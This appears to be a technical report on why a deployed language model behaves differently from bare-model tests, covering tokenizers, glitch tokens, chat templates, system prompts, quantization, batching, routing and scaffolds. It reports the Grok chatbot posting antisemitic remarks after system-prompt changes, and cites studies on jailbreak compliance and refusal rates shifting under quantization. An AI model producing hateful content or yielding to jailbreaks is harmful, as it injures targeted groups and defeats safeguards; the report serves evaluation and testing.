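Software decodes a list of token IDs by looking up the piece of text for each ID and joining the pieces. If the vocabulary includes every byte, encoding a text and then decoding it returns the same text. Two different texts therefore cannot share a list of IDs, because decoding that list would have to return both. This differs from aliasing, in which different signals produce the same samples.

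The steps around the tokenizer can discard information. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, note that implementations often lowercase text, strip accents, remove punctuation or make all white space uniform. Each of these steps gives some different texts the same encoding. Unicode normalisation, which replaces variant characters with standard ones, can do this too. Its mildest form only unifies different codes for the same character. NFKC, a stronger form, also replaces the single character ½ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so "1½ tablets" becomes "11⁄2 tablets".

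Some tokenizers replace anything outside their vocabulary with one "unknown" token, so the model receives the same token for every unknown character. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this if they include every byte, but the one for StarCoder2, a family of coding models, lacks a byte that valid text can contain. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that the tokenizer replaces this byte with the end-of-document marker. The harm is probably small, because the byte occurs only in characters that Unicode has not yet assigned.

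Truncation is more likely to affect a customer. If the pharmacy's software cuts off a pasted leaflet at a fixed length, two leaflets that differ only in their last paragraph reach the model as the same text. The limit on accuracy for identical pictures then applies to these leaflets too.

A reversible tokenizer guarantees only that software can recover the text. The ID for "doses" contains no letters, so the model has to learn from its training data how the word is spelled and what it means.

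### One text, several token sequences

Several token sequences can decode to the same text. With the small vocabulary above, "doses" has five:

- doses
- dose, s
- d, ose, s
- d, o, se, s
- d, o, s, e, s

The tokenizer always produces the first of these, which researchers call the canonical tokenization, but the model can still receive the others. The model may generate "dose" and then "s" in a reply that stays in the conversation. Software may also tokenize two pieces of text separately and join the lists. Gastaldi and colleagues point out that neural networks cannot give any token sequence a probability of exactly zero, so some non-canonical output is unavoidable. A log that stores only text will show "doses" for all five tokenizations.

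### Tokenization bias

A model can learn its training tokens perfectly and still continue a text with the wrong probabilities. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, show this with texts made only of the letters A and B. Suppose that an A is followed by another A 60% of the time and by a B 40% of the time. The vocabulary is A, B and AA, and the tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits:

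AABABAAABAAB → AA | B | A | B | AA | A | B | AA | B

A lone A token is always followed by B, because the tokenizer would have merged two consecutive A's into the single token AA. A perfectly trained model therefore gives B a probability of 1 after a lone A. When a user types "A", the prompt becomes that lone token and the model always continues with B, although the true probability of B after A is 0.4. More training data cannot fix this, because the model's token statistics are already correct.

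The remedy is to count every token that could begin with what the user typed. If half of all texts start with A, the first token is AA with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and a lone A with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Then

P(B comes next, given that the text starts with A) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4

which is correct. Phan and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for longer prompts, and another for BPE. They tested the first on a small GPT-2-style network trained on A and B texts in which each letter depended on the previous three. Ordinary prompting gave badly wrong probabilities, including zeros for continuations that do occur, while the corrected method recovered the true ones.

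Evaluators can have problems when a prompt stops partway through a likely token. If a multiple-choice prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the tokenizer may produce a separate space token, whereas most training text had the space joined to the next word. Deleting the space changes the tokens the model receives, though the two prompts look the same on a screen.

Gastaldi and colleagues proved when tokenization is statistically safe, meaning that as a model gets ever closer to the true token distribution, it also gets ever closer to the true text distribution. This happens exactly when encoding texts and then decoding them leaves their true probabilities unchanged. Lowercasing changes these probabilities. If "US" makes up 30% of a sample and "us" the other 70%, "us" makes up all of it after encoding and decoding.

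The tokenizer with A, B and AA passes because it is fully reversible, but it still produces the bias that Phan and colleagues describe. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole texts, while the bias arises when someone predicts what follows an unfinished text by conditioning on one way of splitting it. The correct prediction can be computed from the same model, but ordinary generation does not compute it.

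### Under-trained tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token ID, and repeatedly finding strange strings near the centre of the whole set. When asked to repeat two of these strings, ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with the leading space) and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

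The pair then asked that GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and gave ChatGPT the few thousand it seemed to get wrong, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that ChatGPT completed into familiar words, such as "ignty" into "sovereignty". The other 133 or so led to stalling, unrelated words or insults. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports that all three tested models repeated the anomalous strings less reliably than ordinary ones.

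Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokenizer's sample included game logs, shop databases and Reddit threads that developers later left out of the model's training data. A username could then get its own token but rarely appear in the training data. ChatGPT seemed to be fixed within days of their post, but the problem persisted in GPT-4. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes the model reading that string as "jndl" or "JDL". The string may come from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting upwards.

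Land and Bartolo made the search for undertrained tokens systematic by looking for traces that a lack of training leaves in the model's weights. Many models have separate embedding tables for input and output. In these models, training updates a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from weight decay, which slowly shrinks all weights. The input embedding of an unseen token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value, so a short embedding vector may be a sign that the token was undertrained.

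Other models use one table for both purposes. Every training step pushes down the probability of all tokens that were not the right answer, so tokens that are never right end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute for each token's embedding E

distance = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as those of unused tokens. The researchers then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. On OLMo, a model with public training data, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens,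 more than 90% of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | extension of an OpenAI tokenizer | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 |
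| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 |

The counts support the suspected cause. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, has only ten confirmed tokens. OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has 178. GPT-J likewise has about three times as many as GPT-2 XL. Most models had between 0.1% and 1% of their vocabulary confirmed. Leftover merge pieces, like "ose" in the example above, are a common source. For StarCoder2, whose tokenizer data is public, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that repeated a string of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

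Researchers could not inspect the weights of closed models, so they asked the models to repeat strings likely to be poorly trained tokens. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, which has other poorly trained tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

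The problem persists in newer open models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks:

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed at least one task | Failed to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 (17.2%) | 11,733 (9.1%) |
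| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 (12.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 21,740 (8.3%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |

These percentages do not show that tokenizers have got worse since 2024. Land and Bartolo counted only tokens that a model almost never produced even when the prompt made them the obvious choice, whereas the third column counts a token if the model miscounts even one letter. Tang and colleagues also ran the Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The two Llama models share a tokenizer, but the smaller one fails on 6,148 more tokens, so an evaluator cannot judge the risk from the tokenizer alone.

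Tang and colleagues cite weaker evidence for current closed models. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition. For Claude Opus 5, they cite a post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), which attributes the odd replies to a prompt that looks unfinished and does not mention a faulty token. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes a related oddity. When sent three dashes and no system prompt, the model wrote whole documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. It did so in none of 24 calls with a system prompt like those in products.

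### How token boundaries change results

To see what token boundaries do on their own, a researcher has to change the split and leave the text alone. Tang and colleagues did this by deleting the last merge rule of every glitch token, so that the tokenizer produced smaller pieces instead. They then repeated the three tasks on the same strings:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens that now passed | 36.8% | 40.7% |
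| Normal tokens that now failed | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Failure rate before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Failure rate after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

The new split fixed more than a third of the failures but caused enough new ones to raise the overall failure rate. In Qwen's tokenizer, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but it is also an intermediate step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" broke into three pieces and the model failed on it.

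Their tool GlitchPatch avoids this by keeping the rules and replacing only the IDs of glitch tokens. For each glitch token, it tries different splits in advance and stores the one that works best. This repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average. The researchers chose the splits using prompts of the same three types as the final test, though worded differently, so results on other tasks are more informative. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them on answering factual questions, copying text exactly and completing names in computer code. Mean accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8% without changes to the weights or the text.

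Spaces also affect where token boundaries fall. In one example from the study, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", a glitch token, as a game about building forts. A customer who leaves out the space in a product name could trigger a similar error.

How a number is split depends on the tokenizer's rules for digits. If it groups digits in threes from the left, "1250" becomes 125 and 0, while "12500" becomes 125 and 00. The first token is the same in both, but it stands for a quantity ten times larger in the second. With a comma, "1,250" splits into 1, the comma and 250. Phan and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse (2024), who link tokenization to poor arithmetic. A test of the pharmacy assistant should therefore include doses written in all the ways that customers write them, including "1250mg" without a comma or a space.

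### What a bare-model test catches and misses

The tokenizer ships with the model, so a bare-model test normally includes it. Such a test can catch under-trained tokens, awkward digit groups and biased continuations, but only if its items contain the strings that trigger them. General benchmarks seem to contain few such strings. On three models, GlitchPatch changed the average score over four standard benchmarks by at most 0.025 percentage points, even though it raised accuracy on affected inputs by more than 20 points. A pharmacy would learn more by asking the model to repeat and spell every product name in its catalogue.

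The test will miss faults that arise because the product handles text differently from the test. StableLM2, a model that Land and Bartolo examined, was meant to split numbers into single digits, and the multi-digit tokens in its vocabulary were untrained. A configuration error let one of the two versions of its tokenizer software produce those tokens anyway, until the developers disabled that version. Before the fix, a tester using the correct version could have found nothing wrong while a product using the faulty one sent the model an untrained token for a dose of 500 mg.

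Software updates can cause similar mismatches. OLMo's vocabulary has more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks. Its tokenizer no longer produces these tokens, although many seem to have occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in version 0.14 of a tokenizer library. The developers of Yi, another open model, advise against using the "fast" version of its tokenizer.

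Ordinary documents can expose a fault that clean test items do not. Windows text files end each line with a carriage return and a line feed. GPT-2's token for the carriage return appears to be untrained, and most of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are punctuation followed by a carriage return. If the test items use only line feeds and the product passes Windows files to the model unchanged, customers will encounter these tokens but testing will miss them. Land and Bartolo recommend preprocessing the tokenizer's training data, the model's training data and users' text in the same way.

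A product can also do better than its bare model. If a company installed GlitchPatch, tests of the bare model would understate the product's accuracy on affected names. The difference would not appear in a text log, because the replacement tokens decode to the same bytes. The company would have to rebuild the table of replacements after each change to the model's weights or tokenizer.

Evaluators can check for such differences by sending the same messages through the product and the test software, logging token IDs as well as text, and comparing the IDs. If the IDs, weights and all other settings match, the model's output probabilities match too, so text handling doesn't contribute to any difference between the test result and the product's behaviour on those messages. The messages should come from real customers, since a tester's own examples may not include a ½ or a Windows line ending.

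## Chat templates, system prompts and serving software

The model receives much more than the customer's question, because the pharmacy's software adds markers and instructions. The company that runs the model decides how precisely to do the arithmetic, which machine does it, and how to pick each token of the reply. All of these choices can change the answer, even though most of them leave the trained weights unchanged.

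### Chat templates

Software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. Suppose the pharmacy's list has two. The system message is "Discuss only products we sell" and the user message is "Can I take these with ibuprofen?" A language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so the chat template has to turn the list into one. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a study of synthetic data, sets out the formats of five open models. In ChatML, the format that Qwen2.5 uses, the two messages become:

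| Part of the sequence, in order | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| marker that opens a turn, the word "system", line break | template |
| Discuss only products we sell | pharmacy |
| marker that closes a turn, line break | template |
| marker that opens a turn, the word "user", line break | template |
| Can I take these with ibuprofen? | customer |
| marker that closes a turn, line break | template |
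| marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant", line break | template |

Other models use other markers, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons. Developers train each chat model on conversations in its own format, so a prompt in a different format is a kind of input that was rare or absent in its training data.

The last row starts the assistant's reply, which makes an answer from the assistant the most likely continuation. This row was missing when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. In Moonshot's 4,000-request test of whether Kimi K2 calls tools correctly, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

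vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults. The template added the assistant's opening only on request, and vLLM silently dropped the request, because for security reasons it passes on only those options that a template function openly declares. The model then continued the conversation as plain text. The next fault affected conversations in which an earlier assistant message had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, and the template printed the structure's code, brackets included, into the prompt. Finally, vLLM's parser discarded any tool call whose ID had an unexpected form. The model tended to write such IDs when the conversation already contained some, and Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model runs.

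After repairs to the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempts. In some of the remaining failures, the model called tools that were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can produce. Kimi K2's perfect record on that service is therefore partly due to software around the model.

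A test of the bare model could easily have missed the main fault. When the engineer built the prompt by hand, as many testers do, and sent it to a lower-level interface, most of the failures disappeared. Testing through the interface that products use was enough to expose the fault.

Markers can also appear twice, typically when the template writes the marker that opens the whole text and the tokenizer adds another. The software raises no error, and the effect depends on the model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed individual parts of the template in three model families and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate changed, but no single part accounted for the changes in every family. The study was mainly about small models that had become less safe after training on a larger model's outputs. They looked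 less safe both with and without the chat format, though by different amounts. A wrong template may therefore change the measured rates without changing which of two models looks safer.

A missing template can also raise a score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions with and without their templates, and all six scored higher without them. The researchers therefore left the template out of their main experiments. This is reasonable in a study of a model's internal layers, but a chat product always applies a template, so the higher score would overstate how well the product does maths.

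### Formatting inside a message

Test prompts often include a few worked examples before the question, and the tester has to choose how to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could rank any of the three models first by choosing the separator. A Llama model nearly nine times larger than the 8B version was just as sensitive.

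GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples in the prompt and 33.0% when "?" did. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most separators did far less harm than the question mark. Stating the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points. Both models date from 2024.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five families of formatting instructions, collecting 140,000 replies. The models differed sharply in how much the format affected them, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the parser could read the answer. A drop in accuracy caused by parsing failures may not matter to a pharmacy customer who reads the reply directly, but it matters a great deal if the pharmacy's software has to read it.

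### System prompts and product settings

A model generates a reply y one token at a time. If s is the system prompt, x the user's message and θ the weights, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y | s, x; θ) = Π P(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

where the product runs over the tokens of the reply. The system prompt appears in every factor, so a new s can change the probability of every token while θ stays the same.

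Differences in system prompts complicate comparisons between models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare models' answers. For a time, the site ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while proprietary models usually came with their suppliers' default instructions. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage, and one of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform comparably.

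In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" added outdated instructions to the bot at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. A longer copy of the statement on an unofficial website, *groks instructies*, includes the claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". According to this copy, xAI disabled the bot on X at 3:13 pm on 8 July, and the fault affected no other service that used a Grok model.

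xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, and blamed three lines. They instructed the bot to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI's explanation is that these lines led the bot to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

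The statement supports the claim that the prompt changed on 7 July and the model did not. The model may still have played a part, since a different model might have behaved better with the same lines. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also edited Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling the bot not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too.

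xAI said it had tested the model alone and then inside the bot, with the system prompt and tools. Both rounds came before the faulty update, so neither could have caught the problem. Testing the live bot after the update could have caught it if the test included hostile threads for the bot to imitate. xAI later simulated such threads to check the repair.

Anthropic had a less dramatic case in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the product worse:

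| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | forgetful, repetitive work and odd choices of tools |
| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | a 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of this affected the API, which other companies' programs use to call the same models. An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API during those weeks would not have detected the decline that Claude Code's users experienced.

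Anthropic's tests had shown that the first trade-off meant slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but it misjudged which of the two users would prefer. The bug was harder to find. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A product test could have caught it only by leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing, so monitoring real sessions was the more realistic way to find it.

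A line in Anthropic's system prompt capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It could have done both before release.

### Quantization

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. A common 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and replaces each weight w with

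w ≈ a · q + b

where q is a whole number from 0 to 15, and a and b are two 16-bit numbers that the whole group shares. The cost is 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

Developers often check that a model's quantized copy is still capable, but less often check whether it refuses the same requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two tests. In one, the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and the model continued from there. In the other, the model wrote its own reply from the start to jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get round a model's refusals. The table gives the change in percentage points after quantization.

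| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after a compliant start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 are statistically significant. A judge model assigned the scores, and it missed many harmful replies that hit the length limit. Based on Kaya's own labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, with a wide 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The quantized Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

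To test whether any change to the weights would have such effects, Kaya also added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. The resulting shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift, so its direction depends on the particular errors a quantization method makes. Another 4-bit format, from the program llama.cpp, changed neither model's refusals, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "4-bit" how a model will behave.

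The 8-bit copies had no significant shift either. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of individual prompts, but those changes cancelled out. Averages over several models can hide larger effects in the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates on 250 safe prompts. Over all models, the rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

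A higher-precision copy of a model can differ more from the one that evaluators tested than a lower-precision copy does. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set in the past, used an 8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B as its reference. One of its main measures stayed stable in a 4-bit copy but not in the 16-bit one. A bare-model test can find all these shifts, but only if the tester uses the exact copy that the product runs instead of the original release.

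### Sampling and batching

The model's network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1, the leading token has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the leading token.

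Sampling settings can distort a comparison. Moonshot AI received many reports of odd benchmark scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking model. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings, and its API now enforces the intended ones.

Random sampling also makes a single attempt unreliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models' flip rate between refusing and complying was 19.4% at temperature 1.0, and testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. At temperature zero, where the software no longer picks tokens at random, the flip rate was still 7.8%.

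Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how identical requests can get different answers at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

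Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same prompt can get different replies because the size of the batch varies. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on how many requests there are. Splitting them differently can change the rounding slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then differs. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no customer can see or control. The unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish was a common explanation, but it is not the main cause, since the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

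The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With replacement code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another serving program adopted the method.

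The type and number of chips can also affect scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied both, along with batch size, and found that scores changed more on hard programming problems than on easy ones. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed much of the variation.

Batching seems to have a real but small effect on refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) found that different batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ordinary tasks, which suggested that safety was especially fragile. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In most of the others, the scoring program had misread a reworded refusal. A larger study of 15 models found no general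 tendency for safety answers to change more than others. In that study, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance.

Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases on one server. The label flipped in 22 of them with the standard code and in none with code whose results do not depend on batch size. A tester who sends a bare model one request at a time cannot observe these flips. Because the flips are rare overall, the tester would need to repeat requests many times at the batch sizes the product uses to find them.

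### Routing and Anthropic's three faults of 2025

A large service runs many copies of each model, and routing software picks one for each request. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The table combines InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarises the company's postmortem, with the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

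| Fault | Models and dates | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error to do with context windows (how much text a model can take in) | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | "a small percentage" overall, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers, which corrupted replies as the model generated them | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | no share given |
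| A compiler bug in the step that selects the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, almost two weeks | no share given |

The log also appears to cover the compiler bug, and it lists Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests as affected too. A compiler translates program code into instructions for a particular chip. This compiler mistranslated a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, so the software could pick a wrong token even when the network's scores were right.

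The faults overlapped, and Anthropic explained that each caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to one cause. A fault that affects a small share of requests is also hard to detect with an ordinary evaluation. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a fault cuts this to 60% for 16% of requests. The overall score falls by 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.5 points from chance alone, so a fall of 3.2 points could be due to chance. If the fault affected 1% of requests, the score would fall by 0.2 points, which is too small to detect.

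InfoQ reports that Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without compromising their privacy. These remedies suggest that the existing tests were too coarse and ran in too few places. One reader, Mike Hearn, objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack basic unit tests. His objection is fair for the compiler bug, because a short program could find such a bug by comparing the selected tokens with a correct list, without querying the model.

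A bare-model test on separate hardware would have missed all three faults. A test through the public interface could have found the corrupted output or the routing error, but only if it ran on the right days and enough of its requests reached the faulty servers. Continuous monitoring was the dependable method, and users did much of it. Anthropic wrote in its log that their detailed reports helped identify and isolate the bugs. InfoQ (2026) described a more systematic example after the Claude Code problems of 2026. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first.

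### One model at several hosts

Anyone with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model, so one model name may refer to many different configurations. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts can keep the name while quantizing or fine-tuning the model, adding safety layers, rewriting prompts, changing the default sampling settings, or sending requests to a related model.

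Moonshot publishes comparisons for Kimi K2. These results, from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025), count the tool calls whose contents matched the required format in tests on 15 November 2025:

| Service or software | Tool calls | Valid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
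| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% |
| Volc | 1,330 | 969 | 72.9% |

Moonshot competes with these hosts, and a correctly formatted tool call is not necessarily a sensible one. Still, a host where a quarter of tool calls are malformed is a serious problem for a product like the pharmacy assistant, which must query a database before it answers.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six services it classed as 8-bit or "turbo" versions scored 5.5 points lower than the 13 it classed as full precision on the maths test MATH-500, and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The paper gives the AIME range across all 19 services as 9.5 points in its results table but 12.5 elsewhere. The competition has only 30 questions, so ten points equal three answers, and a single run can vary that much by chance. Moonshot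 averages 32 attempts at each question when it uses the same competition.

Evaluators can also compare a service's outputs token by token against a reference model, without an answer key. *DiFR* (2025) did this for five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and a 16-bit copy of the model as the reference. The method can show that a service differs from the reference but not why, because heavy quantization and a harmless difference in the chat template can both produce a high score.

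Moonshot released a broader set of six checks for hosts with its Kimi K2.6 model in 2026. The first checks that the service enforces the right sampling settings, and others test for faults in image processing, long replies and tool calls. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Testing the model on Moonshot's own service would miss these faults, because the hosts introduce them. However, all six checks cover settings or capability, so a host could pass them all even if its quantized copy refused fewer dangerous requests than the original.

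## Agent scaffolds

The stages covered so far affect a single call to the model. A scaffold makes several calls for one request and determines what text goes into each. It can pass on a question unchanged, add to it or leave part of it out, so the answer may change even if the weights, the template and the serving software stay the same.

### One question through three scaffolds

Suppose a tester asks the pharmacy assistant which painkiller is safest for someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The options are (A) aspirin, (B) ibuprofen, (C) paracetamol and (D) naproxen. The usual answer is C, because the other three increase the risk of bleeding. A bare-model test sends the question in one call and reads the letter in the reply.

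ReAct is a scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use. The model first writes a thought, for example that it needs to look up how a drug interacts with warfarin. It then writes an action, such as a database query. The scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the text as an observation, and calls the model again with the full text. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of an action, or after a fixed number of rounds.

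In a multi-agent review, the same model often plays two roles under different instructions. The first call produces a draft answer. The second gives the question and the draft to a critic, with a system prompt to look for errors and unsafe advice. For a question about warfarin, for example, the critic might object that regular high doses of paracetamol can strengthen the drug's effect. A third call returns the objection to the first agent, which keeps or changes its answer.

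In map-reduce, one call splits the question into parts, such as "How does warfarin work?" and "Which painkillers are safe for most adults?" Separate calls, known as workers, answer one part each, and a final call, the reducer, merges their answers. The worker for the second part gets no information about the warfarin or the four options, so it may well recommend ibuprofen. The reducer has the full question, but it will choose B if it relies on that worker's answer.

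### Direct calls against three scaffolds

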